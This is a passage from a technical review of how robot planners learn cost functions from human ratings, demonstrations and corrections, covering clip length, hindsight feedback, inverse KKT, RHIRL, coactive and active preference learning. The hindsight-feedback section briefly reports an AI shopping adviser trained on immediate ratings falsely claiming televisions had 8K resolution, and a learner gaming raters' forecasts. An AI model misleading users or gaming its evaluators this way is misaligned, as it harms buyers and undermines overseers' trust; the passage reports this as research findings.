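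Changing the question takes no extra work, but the evidence that it helps is weak. Asking about immediate outcomes raised agreement with the visible total by ten percentage points. That is about 45 answers, fewer than the 50 pairs each person saw, so one or two unusual raters could have produced much of the difference. In their statistical tests, the researchers compared individual answers without accounting for the fact that only nine people per group gave them. They also excluded 33 of the 60 participants, mostly because of problems with comprehension or attention.

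Asking about decision-making made no clear difference, perhaps because people were already thinking about it. Another experiment added tunnels that moved the van to a random place, so a good decision could turn out badly. With ten people per group, new wordings again changed the share of matching answers by only a few percentage points, and the question about decision-making changed it in the wrong direction.

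### What to ask for when the planner is short-sighted

An MPC engineer who can calculate the cost-to-go from a model of the machine needs human comparisons only to learn the stage cost. Answers about the visible part of the clip are best for this, so it makes sense to ask about immediate outcomes and to train raters if there is time. An engineer without such a model may also want the raters' forecasts of what happens after the clip, which the ordinary question seems to draw out.

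Asking both questions about the same clips could also be useful. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* suggests collecting separate sets of answers for different preference models, because each set contains information that the others lack, as in the earlier example of the gamble. For MPC, the difference between the two sets of answers might help separate the stage cost from the terminal cost, though none of these experiments tested this.

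Clear instructions don't make up for uninformative clips. People trained on the visible total gave answers that matched it well, but a program that assumed partial return often failed to learn good driving from those answers because the data contained too few pairs in which one trip ended early. Adding 50 simulated answers about such pairs made near-optimal driving more common.

Raters may also use their answers to influence what a machine learns. According to earlier research cited in the same paper, people often change their answers when they believe those answers will train a machine, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. For example, a rater who wants to discourage speeding might reject a clip of fast driving that did no harm.

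### How long the clips should be

The usual clip length of one to two seconds goes back to Christiano and colleagues in 2017. They found that comparing longer clips was much more useful than comparing single frames, although less useful per frame shown. Shorter clips saved raters little time, because they still needed a moment to understand what they were looking at. These findings are about efficiency and don't show how much of the future people considered when they answered.

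Later experiments have mostly used clips of similar length. *S-EPOA* (2024) used clips of 1.5 seconds, and *STAIR* (2025) used clips of about one second. In both, the raters were the researchers themselves, who knew the tasks well and could probably guess what would happen next better than most people.

The written instructions in *S-EPOA* also limit what its raters' answers can show. Raters comparing clips of a simulated two-legged robot were told to prefer the clip in which it stood upright, and to consider speed only if it was upright in both clips or in neither. These instructions direct attention to what is on the screen. They also set a strict order of priorities, like that of the simulated rater who put settling time before force, and a sum of costs can only approximate such an order.

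Few studies seem to have varied clip length with human raters, and most of the evidence comes from simulated raters. Knox and colleagues varied clips from 1 to 20 moves in 30 random versions of the delivery task, using formulas to simulate the raters' choices. When the formula used partial return, longer clips led to good driving more often, especially when the simulated choices contained no errors. When it used regret, length mattered little, because the judgment of even a one-move clip reflected everything that would follow. At 20 moves, the two formulas did about equally well.

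A regret formula, though, assumes perfect knowledge of the future, which people don't have. According to *SP3O*, the best clip length depends on the size of the raters' forecasting errors, so an engineer would first have to measure those errors.

In a small experiment, the engineer could measure how well people forecast the rest of a motion by showing one group the first second of each motion and another group the whole motion. If both groups prefer the same motions, people forecast well enough for short clips to be safe. On the delivery robot's two routes, for instance, only raters who hadn't foreseen the ramp would change their answer once they saw it.

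The safest option is to show raters whole trajectories. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, propose a method that uses comparisons to correct a handwritten reward. They ask for preferences between whole trajectories to avoid wrong assumptions about what raters judge. Their raters were simulated, so their experiments don't test whether people can judge whole trajectories reliably. Whole trajectories are also impractical for long tasks, since a rater would have to watch a robot vacuum cleaner for eight hours to see whether it is charged by morning.

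### Showing the consequences before asking

The engineer could show raters the clip and then tell them the outcome, instead of showing the whole trajectory. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *RLHS* with language models that advise people on what to buy.

In the main task, an adviser could see the prices and features of three products, while the shopper couldn't see the features and had to ask about them. A larger language model played the shopper, made a decision and then said which of two conversations it preferred. For one version of the adviser, the shopper stated its preference immediately after the decision, while for the other it first learned something about the outcome, such as whether the product met its needs. Each version was trained on about 10,000 of these comparisons.

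Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and gave each of them one of the two advisers. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could ask about the feature and the price before deciding whether to buy. They then rated the adviser from 1 to 5. Buyers next learned whether the product met the requirement. Everybody gave a second rating, and buyers could return the product.

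| Result | Adviser trained on immediate answers | Adviser trained on answers given in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Quality of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, measured by returns | 64% | 23% |

The quality of a decision is −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, depending on how its price compares with that of the cheapest suitable one. Before people learned the outcome, they rated the two advisers almost equally, although one led them to make much worse purchases. In one example from Liang and colleagues, an adviser trained on immediate answers claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. For that kind of adviser, people's first ratings had no significant correlation with the quality of their decisions.

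This evidence comes from conversations, and a robot arm can't make verbal claims to a rater. But raters in motion control also have to rely on a forecast when the consequences come after the clip ends. A program that learns from their answers will learn to produce anything that makes the forecast more favourable, whether or not it improves the outcome. That could be a pose that looks promising when the clip ends, as when a robot hand earned praise for being in front of a ball without holding it. The effect sizes in the table don't carry over to motion control, since they depend on how persuasive the adviser was.

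People evaluated the finished advisers in the experiment, but a language model made all the training comparisons. People's second ratings show that learning the outcome changes their judgements. Training on human judgements made in hindsight seems likely to produce a better adviser, but the experiment didn't test this.

### When the simulator is wrong

The natural way to give raters hindsight about a robot's behavior is to continue each clip in simulation and show them where it leads, perhaps sped up. However, the simulated consequences are only as accurate as the simulator. The human study doesn't resolve this problem, because its participants learned whether the product really met their requirement.

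Liang and colleagues reply that a simulator can be useful even if it makes mistakes, because its errors make the answers less accurate but don't reward deception. In their method, the simulated outcome depends only on what the shopper did, not on what the adviser said. A false claim about a television doesn't change what the simulated shopper finds in the box, so the adviser gains nothing by sounding optimistic.

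This argument is weaker for MPC. The planner searches for the actions with the lowest cost according to its model of the machine. If the model is wrong somewhere, the search tends to find plans that exploit the error. A simulated continuation that uses the same model will repeat the error, so the plan will look good to the raters too. The errors are then not independent of the behaviour people are judging.

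In the delivery robot example, the clips might stop just before the ramp on route A. If the simulator underestimates the cost of the ramp as 4 instead of 9, A appears to cost 7 against 6 for B, and the logistic model still gives B a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. But if the simulator has no ramp at all, using its continuation is no better than asking raters who consider only the clip, and much worse than asking someone who knows the building and would have expected the ramp.

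A simulated continuation of a clip is most useful where the simulator predicts more accurately than the raters can. It often does for physical details, such as whether an arm moving at a certain speed can stop in time, but less often for what people will mind. The continuation should come from a different model than the planner's, preferably a more detailed one. The engineer can check the continuations for a sample of clips by letting the real machine finish the motion.

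If raters watch the simulated continuation, the learning program has to include those steps when it adds up the costs. If it counts only the original clip, it will attribute the ramp's cost to the floor, just as it did with raters who foresaw the ramp by themselves. Including the simulated steps also provides direct information about the cost of climbing.

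## Robot experiments that infer costs from demonstrated motion

A demonstration covers the whole task, so nobody has to guess what would have happened after a clip ends. But inverse optimal control (IOC) assumes that the demonstrated motion was close to optimal, which is rarely quite true when a person guides a robot's arm.

### Turning a motion into equations

At the minimum of a smooth cost, the slope with respect to every position in the plan is zero. In *Inverse KKT*, Englert, Vien and Toussaint (2017) use this fact to infer a cost's weights from a demonstration. They write the slopes at the demonstrated positions in terms of the unknown weights, then choose the weights that bring the slopes closest to zero.

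Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner starts one metre from its dock and makes a single two-second trip. It is 0.4 metres away after the first second and 0.2 metres away after the next. Let $a$ be the weight on the squared distance left after each step, and $b$ the weight on squared effort. The total cost is

$$J=a\left(x_1^2+x_2^2\right)+b\left[(1-x_1)^2+(x_1-x_2)^2\right],$$

and its slopes at the demonstrated positions are

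$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_1}=0.8(a-b),\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_2}=0.4(a-b).$$

Both slopes are zero when $a=b$. They are also zero when both weights are zero, which would fit any motion, so Englert and colleagues require the weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. Each weight is then 0.5. Recordings contain errors, though. If the first position reads 0.45 metres instead of 0.4, no allowed weights make both slopes zero, and the weights that minimize the sum of squared slopes have $a$ equal to 0.79 times $b$.

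The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which give the method its name, extend the zero-slope rule to motions with limits. Suppose the motor can drive at most half a metre per second. With $a=b$, the best trip now passes 0.5 and 0.25 metres. The slope at the first position is no longer zero, because driving further in that step would lower the total cost if the limit allowed it. The KKT conditions add an unknown called a multiplier, which can cancel a slope that pushes against a limit, but only at steps where the motion touches that limit. In the example, the multiplier cancels the slope at the first position, and the second position still gives $a=b$. A program that left out the limit would infer $a=0.625b$, because it would attribute the effect of the limit to a higher relative cost of driving.

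If the cost is a weighted sum of squared features, a formula eliminates the multipliers and leaves the sum of squared slopes in the form $w^{\top}\Lambda w$, where $w$ contains the weights and $\Lambda$ depends only on the demonstrations, features and constraints. Standard software minimises this quickly without planning any motions. Black-box methods repeatedly try weights, plan a motion with them and compare it with the demonstration.

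Like most IOC methods, this one assumes a single plan carried out from start to finish. If the vacuum cleaner replans every second with a two-step horizon, the two slopes imply different weights, $a=0.9b$ and $a=1.5b$. The compromise between them is within half a per cent of the true answer, $a=b$, but only because the two errors happen to cancel.

### From a simulated arm to a real door

Englert and colleagues first tested whether their method could recover cost weights they had chosen themselves. A simulated arm with seven joints had to hold its hand near a target from step 25 to step 30 of a 50-step motion. The method found the right interval and approximately the right weights from three optimal demonstrations.

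The method was extremely sensitive to noise. It failed, missing the target by more than a centimetre in the newly planned motion, once random errors added to the demonstrations had a standard deviation above 0.00002. If the errors are in radians, as is usual for joint angles, that is about a thousandth of a degree. The likely cause is a cost on squared acceleration. Independent errors at neighbouring steps make a smooth motion look very jerky, so the slopes of that cost become steep everywhere.

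The next task was to slide a box across a table, using three computer-generated demonstrations to learn 537 parameters. Inverse KKT took 49 seconds, while a black-box search took almost two hours and its planned motions had 26 times the squared error. The learned cost also produced sensible motions for new starting positions and targets of the box, although the simulation covered only geometry, not the physics of sliding.

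Englert and colleagues guided the arm of a real PR2 robot by hand through two tasks, with two demonstrations of each. The first task was to turn a handle and open a door, and the learned cost generated motions for other starting positions and door angles. For the second, they demonstrated how to close two of the four drawers in a shelf, and the robot could then close all four. They show the resulting motions but give no success rates. They could judge only the motion because nobody knows the true cost of a person's demonstration.

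The robot opened the door even though no one can guide its arm to within a thousandth of a degree of the optimum. The constraints probably explain much of this success, because they held the gripper to the handle whatever the weights were. Several of the learned costs also concerned only where the gripper or the door should be at a few key moments. Success on these tasks is therefore good evidence that the method can produce useful motions, but weak evidence that it finds accurate weights.

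### When noise hides a limit

Constraints also make the method sensitive to measurement noise. If the vacuum cleaner's top speed of 0.5 metres per second is measured as 0.49, the program treats the robot as below its limit and drops the multiplier. Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger (2025), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation*, point out that a noisy reading practically never equals the limit exactly, so the standard method ignores every limit. A simple repair is to treat any reading above the limit as equal to it, but this still misses the readings just below.

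Their method replaces each limit with a penalty for exceeding it, and smooths the penalty according to the amount of noise. The limit can then influence the estimate even if the average reading falls slightly short of it. They prove that with perfect demonstrations, their method gives the same weights as the original method.

They tested all three versions on simulated machines whose true weights lay between 3 and 10. Each estimate used ten noisy recordings of the same ten-step plan. The table gives the average error in the weights when the noise was 5 per cent of the typical action.

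| Machine | Standard inverse KKT | Simple repair | Smoothed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass on a spring | 4.34 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Pendulum | 8.60 | 8.50 | 0.86 |
| Car-like vehicle | 372.84 | 3.19 | 0.25 |

The pendulum's true weights were 10 on position, 5 on velocity and 7 on effort. Since $\sqrt{5^2+7^2}=8.60$, the standard method seems to have kept the position weight at its true value to fix the scale and set the other two to zero. An engineer who trusted this result would conclude that the demonstrator didn't care about speed or effort.

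The smoothed penalty also tolerated a slightly wrong model. When the program's assumed vehicle length was off by up to 5 per cent, the error rose only from 0.25 to 0.61. But Rickenbach and colleagues measured only the weights. They didn't use them to plan new motions, whether from other starting states or over other horizons, so it isn't clear how much an error of 0.86 would affect the pendulum's motion.

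### Good motions without the true weights

In *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025) also knew the true weights but scored the motion instead. Their program starts with small weights and plans a motion. It then changes the weights to lower the demonstration's cost relative to that motion's, plans again, and keeps the change only if the new motion is closer to the demonstration in its features or its cost.

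The program chooses the change that maximises the probability that a rater following the logistic preference model would prefer the demonstration to the generated motion. The method can use several generated motions at once, but each update in these experiments used only the latest. In effect, the program learned from comparisons in which the demonstration was always preferred.

In the main test, a simulated Kuka arm with seven joints had to reach a target around four boxes. The program learned the cost's 37 weights from one demonstration. The first motions it generated went straight through the boxes to the target, and from these it learned that the cost had to account for the boxes. It needed 14 generated motions in total. An older method that samples variations close to the demonstration used 55. Another method used 20, but the arm hardly moved with the cost it learned.

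Under the true cost function, the motion planned with the learned weights had a cost 14 per cent higher than the best possible one. When Mehrdad and colleagues moved the boxes and the target, its cost was twice the best possible. Yet in the new layout, the motion planned with the true weights hit the boxes, while the one planned with the learned weights avoided them. They had tuned the true weights for the first layout, and those weights worked badly in the second. A score under the "true" cost therefore measures agreement with a formula, not necessarily how well the robot does the task.

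In simpler tests with a point moving around obstacles, the learned cost also worked from new starting positions. However, every motion followed a single plan, and Mehrdad and colleagues leave combining their method with MPC to future work.

With human demonstrators, there are no true weights to check the inferred ones against. *Minimal Observations Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Predicting Human Box-Lifting Motions* (2025) applies the method, with ten candidate costs based on biomechanics, to predict how people move when lifting heavy boxes. Prediction is difficult even for simple reaching movements. In earlier research on these, the joint angles predicted from the fitted costs were wrong by about 7 degrees on average and sometimes by more than 30.

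### Matching an expert a few steps at a time

Xu, Gao and Hsu (2022), in *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build replanning into the learning itself. Their method, RHIRL, learns a neural network that assigns a cost to each state, while the cost of effort has a fixed quadratic form. It repeats four steps along each simulated run:

1. From the current state, sample many action sequences of K steps and simulate them.
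2. Give more weight to sequences with a low cost under the current network.
3. Lower the cost of the states that the expert visited during the same K steps, and raise the cost of the states in the weighted samples.
4. Apply the first action of the weighted average sequence and move on by one step.

Write $S$ for the total state cost over K steps, $\theta$ for the parameters of the network, and $\lambda$ for a constant that sets how strongly the second step favours cheap sequences. The third step follows the gradient

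$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}\approx\frac{1}{\lambda}\left(\left\langle\frac{\partial S}{\partial\theta}\right\rangle_{\text{expert}}-\left\langle\frac{\partial S}{\partial\theta}\right\rangle_{\text{planner}}\right),$$

where the angle brackets are averages. Learning stops when the expert's states and the planner's states pull the network equally hard in opposite directions. The program needs only the states the expert visited, not the expert's actions, but it does need a simulator that it can restart from any state.

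Small mismatches could add up over a long task. The paper proves that if the mismatch in every window, measured as a KL divergence, is less than $\varepsilon$, then after $T$ steps the total variation distance between the distributions of states that the controller and the expert visit is less than $T\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$. This distance can never exceed 1, so for a task of 1,000 steps the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below two millionths. The bound is interesting mainly because it grows in proportion to the length of the task, whereas the standard bound for directly copying an expert's actions grows with the square of the length.

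All the tests were simulated, and the demonstrators were trained programs. Xu and colleagues scored each learned cost by running a controller optimised for it and adding up the true reward. The table compares RHIRL with f-IRL, a leading method that matches the expert's states over the whole task. All scores are fractions of the expert's noise-free score. In the last three columns, the cost is still learned from noise-free demonstrations, but strong random noise disturbs the controller's actions.

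| Task | RHIRL, no noise | f-IRL, no noise | Expert, with noise | RHIRL, with noise | f-IRL, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | 1.05 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Walker (two legs) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Ant (four legs) | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Car racing from images | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

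A sixth task, balancing a pendulum, has negative scores, which make such ratios hard to interpret. Without noise, the two methods were about equal on the legged robots. With noise, RHIRL did better on all five tasks. Its low score on the ant is mostly due to the noise, since even the expert kept only 4 per cent of its own score. On the hopper, the low score seems to be due to the learned cost, because the expert scored 0.90 under the same conditions.

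Xu and colleagues tuned every method's settings on each task, apparently using the true score. An engineer without a true score couldn't do that, so the figures are probably somewhat optimistic for all the methods.

They also varied the horizon on the hopper, where the expert scored 3,222. With K = 5, the score rose quickly and then levelled off at about 1,100. With K = 20, it reached 3,072 and passed 3,000 in under a million simulated steps. With K = 100, it reached 3,083 but took more than ten million simulated steps to pass 3,000. Five planning steps were too few here, and the learned cost did not make up for the short horizon, although in principle it can by including what happens later. The effective-horizon theorem does give a reason to prefer short horizons when demonstrations are scarce.

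This experiment changed the learning and control horizons together, so it doesn't show how a cost learned with K = 20 would perform in a planner with K = 100. The vacuum cleaner's weight in the cost was 1.5 at one horizon and 1 at another, which suggests that the learned cost might perform poorly at a different horizon. Xu and colleagues also note that learning from short local plans may tie the cost to the planner that produced them, and they leave the question open.

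### Inverse MPC for people and cars

Researchers who study low back pain have fitted an MPC cost to a person's movements. The participant tried to stay upright on a tilting seat while a robot applied changing torques. The experimenters could measure the lean of the lower and upper body, but not the torque of the trunk muscles. Their program therefore started with trial weights, simulated a torque-limited MPC controller that used them, compared the simulated angles with the recorded ones, and adjusted the weights.

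In a simulated example, this procedure recovered the true weights. With the recordings of one participant, it inferred a cost dominated by the squared sum of the upper-body and lower-body angles. The experimenters considered this sensible because it reflected the instructions, and the simulated motion fitted the recorded motion acceptably. Both are fairly weak tests of the weights, because nearly any controller that keeps a person upright will keep the angles small, and different sets of weights fit about equally well. To choose between these sets, the experimenters used a tenth of the procedure's objective to keep the weight matrix well conditioned, which broadly means preferring weights of similar size. The inferred priorities therefore partly reflect the experimenters' choice. They also had to choose the planning horizon, and the fit can be good even if that choice is wrong.

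People may well replan as they move. In another experiment, researchers learned a cost function from motion-capture recordings of pairs of people assembling something together. They then predicted one person's motion by replanning with that cost function as the partner moved, and their predictions seem to have been better than the baselines'. This supports replanning as a way to predict people's motion, though the experiment still tested the predicted motion and not the cost function itself.

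For cars, an engineer can learn the planner's target trajectory instead of its cost weights. Grigorescu and Zaha (2025), in *Inverse RL Scene Dynamics Learning for Nonlinear Predictive Control in Autonomous Vehicles*, train a neural network to turn recent range-sensor readings and vehicle states into a desired trajectory and a correction to the vehicle model. An MPC controller then follows that trajectory. They tested this in a simulator, on a mobile robot indoors and outdoors, and in a full-size car on public roads, measuring errors in the vehicle's position and heading. These experiments have no true cost to recover, but they provide evidence from real roads, which the more careful tests of recovered weights lack.

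### Teaching a short planner with a long plan

A computer, rather than a person, can supply the demonstration when an engineer already has the right cost but the controller has no time to plan far ahead. After each attempt, the computer makes a long plan, and the learning program reshapes the cost until short-horizon planning imitates that plan. A 2016 paper presented this method and tested it on tasks that included inserting a peg with a PR2 robot.

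For a robot vacuum cleaner that plans one step ahead and weights distance and effort equally, the program would raise the weight $w$ on distance from 1 to the Riccati value of 1.62. The robot would then cover 62 per cent of the remaining distance each second instead of 50 per cent, as it would with a long plan.

Here the true cost is known, and the aim is to replace it with a different one. Accurately recovering the original weights would be a failure, since it would return the planner to 50 per cent. However, the reshaped cost suits only the horizon it was designed for. If a faster computer later allows a long horizon, the engineer has to go back to the original weights, because with $w=1.62$ the robot would cover 70 per cent.

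The same method could improve a cost learned from comparisons. A program would learn the stage cost from raters' comparisons, use it to make long plans, and fit a second cost to those plans for the short-horizon planner. The raters wouldn't have to know anything about the horizon, but the long plans could magnify any error in the learned stage cost.

### What comparisons can borrow from demonstrations

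The program assumes that the demonstrator preferred the recorded motion to slight variations of it, so one demonstration in effect provides a large number of comparisons. This explains why a single demonstration could have so much influence on the Kuka arm's 37 weights. It also explains the sensitivity to noise, because the program treats every tremor in the recording as something the demonstrator preferred to a smoother motion. A rater who compares two clips judges only those two motions, not all the motions in between.

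The Kuka experiment suggests showing raters the planner's latest motion. That motion is optimized for the current cost, so its mistakes show what the cost is missing. A rater would immediately reject a motion in which the arm goes through a box, and that answer would correct the cost as the demonstration did. As learning continues, the planner's motion becomes almost identical to the demonstration. The program can still treat the demonstration as better, but a rater would have to guess, so the last few per cent of accuracy would probably take far more answers than the 14 motions in that experiment.

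But demonstrations can't show whether raters who watch a one-second clip think about what comes next, how often they make mistakes, or whether they judge a clip by its total cost or its worst moment. Also, in most of the experiments with known costs, the demonstrator was an optimisation program that actually minimised the assumed kind of cost, which is a much more favourable case than a human rater.

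Demonstrations also reveal little about how bad different failures are. Someone who always steers the arm clear of both the wall and the vase gives little sign of which would be worse to hit. The difference matters when the planner can't avoid both, and a rater can judge it by comparing two simulated collisions.

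## Robot experiments in which people compare or correct motions

Simulated raters and computer-generated demonstrations follow formulas, so they can't show how well ordinary people teach a robot. Studies with real people can, but researchers can't observe a person's true cost function, so they judge the learned one indirectly. They can ask whether people like the robot's motion, check whether the learned cost function predicts new answers, or measure whether the robot does its task. These measures can disagree: a cost function may predict most answers and still make an arm miss its target, and someone may like the way an arm sets down a cup that tips over a minute later.

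### Improving the robot's suggestion

People can often improve a motion even if they couldn't perform a good one from scratch. *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (Jain, Wojcik and colleagues, 2013) uses this ability in a teaching method called coactive learning. The robot proposes a trajectory, the person supplies a slightly better one, and the program adjusts its weights. The person can either click on a better trajectory in a ranked list shown in a simulator, or take hold of the arm and move one point of the path by hand while the motors counteract gravity.

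The program scores each trajectory by a weighted sum of features, and higher scores are better. If $\phi(y)$ lists the features of the robot's trajectory and $\phi(\bar y)$ those of the improved one, the update is

$$w\leftarrow w+\phi(\bar y)-\phi(y).$$

Suppose the robot tilts a mug by 20 degrees and the person reduces the tilt to 5 degrees. The weight on tilt falls by 15, so tilted trajectories score lower next time.

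The corrections don't have to be good, only better. Suppose each one closes at least a share $\alpha$ of the gap between the robot's trajectory and the best one, measured by the person's own score. Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, prove that the average gap over $T$ rounds is then at most

$$\frac{2C\lVert w^*\rVert}{\alpha\sqrt T},$$

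where $w^*$ contains the person's true weights and $C$ is the largest possible size of a feature vector. The proof tracks the product $w^*\cdot w$. Each correction raises it by exactly the improvement the person made, so after $T$ rounds it equals the total improvement. But the size of $w$ is at most $2C\sqrt T$, because every update moves away from the trajectory that the program currently scores highest. The total improvement is therefore at most $2C\sqrt T\lVert w^*\rVert$, and dividing by $\alpha T$ gives the bound.

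Halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. If each correction closes only a tenth of the gap to the best trajectory, the bound is ten times as high as when the person always shows the best trajectory. Consistent mistakes are more serious because more rounds don't reduce their effect. If corrections fall short of the assumed improvement by $\xi$ on average, they add $\xi/\alpha$ to the bound.

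In the 2016 study, five students each trained a two-armed Baxter robot on ten grocery checkout tasks, such as moving a carton of eggs. Each task took about three clicks, two corrections by hand and five and a half minutes. On average, the students rated their own final trajectories 3.8 out of 5 and those trained by other users 3.6. Jain and colleagues report a typical difference of 0.6, but this figure ignores which rating was higher, and for two of the five users the other users' trajectories scored higher. Two more people trained a PR2 robot on household tasks, and the two ratings were almost the same. People can evidently train a robot in minutes to move in a way they find fairly good, but these results give little evidence that each person needed their own cost function.

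A larger test used experts' ratings of 1,300 grocery trajectories. Each method's score was the rating of the trajectory it ranked first, divided by the highest rating available. Averaged over 20 rounds of feedback, coactive learning scored 0.89 and a planner with hand-coded rules scored 0.57. A method that learned from feedback but treated each improved trajectory as the best possible one scored 0.45. A person who fixes one bad point hasn't endorsed the rest of the path, so this method makes the same kind of error as a program that misjudges a demonstrator's options.

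The robot planned whole trajectories, and many of the features each describe a large part of the motion, such as the greatest tilt in each third. These features suit people who judge a motion by its worst moment, but an MPC planner couldn't simply add them up step by step.

### Choosing the next question

Choosing between two trajectories is easier than improving one, but each answer gives at most one bit of information, so the pairs should be informative. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that creates pairs of driving trajectories for which the person's answer is expected to rule out as many candidate rewards as possible.

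With two positive weights, only their ratio matters, so each candidate is a direction between 0 and 90 degrees. Each pair of trajectories determines an angle, and a faultless answer rules out every direction on one side of it. If the program always picks a pair that splits the remaining range in half, ten answers narrow 90 degrees to less than a tenth of a degree. With more weights, each pair defines a plane through the space of weights, and the program looks for a pair whose plane halves the remaining volume.

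Real answers contain mistakes, so they make candidates less likely instead of ruling them out. Let $p$ be the probability that the person picks the first trajectory, averaged over all candidates. The share of the volume that the program expects to remove is

$$p(1-p)+(1-p)p=2p(1-p),$$

which is greatest, at one half, when $p$ is 50 per cent. In driving simulations, Sadigh and colleagues found that this approached the true reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions or didn't create new trajectories for them. They also ran a study with people. Later researchers noted that the learned rewards were similar across its participants, and suggested that richer features might be needed to tell one driver's taste from another's.

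The formula has a flaw. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*, prove that showing the same trajectory twice also gets the highest possible score, because $p$ is then 50 per cent whatever the person wants. They instead choose the pair with the greatest information gain:

$$\text{uncertainty about the answer}-\text{average uncertainty if the weights were known}.$$

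For two identical trajectories, both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is zero. If half the candidates are certain of one answer and the other half are certain of the opposite, the gain is 1 bit. At 88 per cent confidence, the gain falls to 0.47 bits. The formula therefore favours questions that the program can't answer but the person can. In the MPC experiments with simulated raters, the distance between trajectories served a similar purpose.

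Bıyık and colleagues compared the two formulas with 15 people on two simulated tasks, driving and tossing an object into a basket, and with 12 people watching a real Fetch robot. For each task, each person answered 15 questions from each formula. People found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks. On the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the trajectory planned with the reward learned from their answers to those questions. On the real robot, they judged only the questions. To encourage consistent answers, the researchers asked people to rank the features before the comparisons. This may have made their answers fit a weighted sum of the features better than they otherwise would have.

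When a program uses a model to select the pairs of trajectories that people compare, the quality of its questions depends on that model. If the cost lacks a feature that people care about, the fitted weights depend on which pairs people see, and the program selects those pairs using the wrong model.

### A demonstration first, then comparisons

Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, combined demonstrations with comparisons because good demonstrations are hard to get and learning from comparisons is slow. In the later version by Bıyık and colleagues, called DemPref, a demonstration provides a rough estimate of the weights, and comparisons then refine it.

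A demonstration is more useful before the comparisons than after them, because the program can use it to choose better questions. Suppose a robot arm should reach a target, stay low and avoid a box. After one demonstration, the program can infer that reaching the target probably matters, and ask how close to the box the arm may go in order to stay low.

Bıyık and colleagues prove that starting with demonstrations yields at least as much information as starting with questions. The argument is clear for a single question, since the best question chosen using the demonstration should be expected to reveal at least as much as one chosen without it. The argument is less secure for a series of questions, because the program picks each one without planning the later ones, a method they acknowledge has no general guarantee. In their simulations, starting with the demonstration was consistently but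 only slightly better.

Having a demonstration at all made a bigger difference. In simulations with demonstrations from MPC, one demonstration plus 10 comparisons did as well as 30 comparisons alone in driving, 35 in Lunar Lander and 20 with a Fetch arm. Three demonstrations were worse than one with the Fetch arm, which Bıyık and colleagues attribute to their lower quality.

Fifteen people then taught a real Fetch arm in two ways. One was inverse reinforcement learning from five demonstrations, which people gave by steering the arm with a keyboard. The other was DemPref with one demonstration and 15 comparisons, still chosen with the older volume formula. For each learned reward, a program trained a controller by trial and error in simulation. Each person then watched three runs per method on the real arm, in a different layout from the one used for teaching.

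People thought the DemPref arm did the task better, and more of them wanted to use that system again. They didn't find it significantly easier to use, and several disliked waiting about 45 seconds for each question, or 11 minutes in total. In one test layout, the box stood closer to the robot, and arms trained only from demonstrations sometimes didn't try to reach the target because the learned reward put too much weight on avoiding the box. The study reports people's ratings but not how often each arm succeeded at the task.

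Demonstrations would be insufficient even if people could steer better. Bıyık and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do. If so, a car that perfectly inferred a cost function from its owner's driving would still have the wrong one.

### Teaching a style of movement

Zhou and Dragan (2018), in *Cost Functions for Robot Motion Style*, learned costs that make an arm look happy, sad or hesitant while it does an ordinary task such as handing something over. An expert compared pairs of trajectories and chose the one that better expressed the style, 16 times each for happy and sad and 15 times for hesitant. A trajectory optimiser then minimised the learned style cost plus a penalty on long movements between neighbouring points, over all ten points of the motion.

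With three hand-designed features, the learned weights were easy to interpret. The sad cost was lower when the gripper stayed low, close to the base and pointing towards the floor. The happy cost mainly rewarded height. The hesitant cost also had a separate weight on the speed of each movement, and the program learned to reward speed in the first four movements and penalise it afterwards.

Online participants who had not taught the robot judged its motions on tasks with new starting and target positions. Sixty people rated the styles, and 30 ranked the motions from most to least happy, sad and hesitant. Costs with hand-designed features and neural-network costs learned from the same number of answers did about equally well overall, and both conveyed the styles better than a neutral motion. This is a stronger test than asking the expert who taught the robot, because it shows that other people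 recognise the intended styles.

The hesitant cost would fail in a receding-horizon controller that counted movements from the start of each plan. The controller carries out only the first movement of each plan, which this cost rewards for being fast, so the arm would never hesitate. The cost would need to depend on the distance to the target or the time since the task began.

### When a push is about something else

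A person correcting a robot by hand can accidentally change more of the motion than they intend, which isn't a risk when they click on a trajectory. Suppose an arm carries a cup too close to someone, who pushes the arm away and happens to lower it a little. If the cost includes height above the table but not distance from people, the program wrongly learns that this person wants the cup held lower.

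Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, address this by checking whether the push makes sense as an attempt to change something in the cost. Estimating the weights and the relevance of the push together would take too long while the arm is moving, so the program does it in stages:

1. It bends the planned path in the direction of the push and calculates the features of the new path.
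2. It finds the weakest push that would have changed those features by the same amount.
3. It compares the strength of the actual push $u$ with that of the weakest one $u^*$, using
$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\left(\lVert u\rVert^2-\lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)},$$
where $k$ is the number of motor torques that describe a push.
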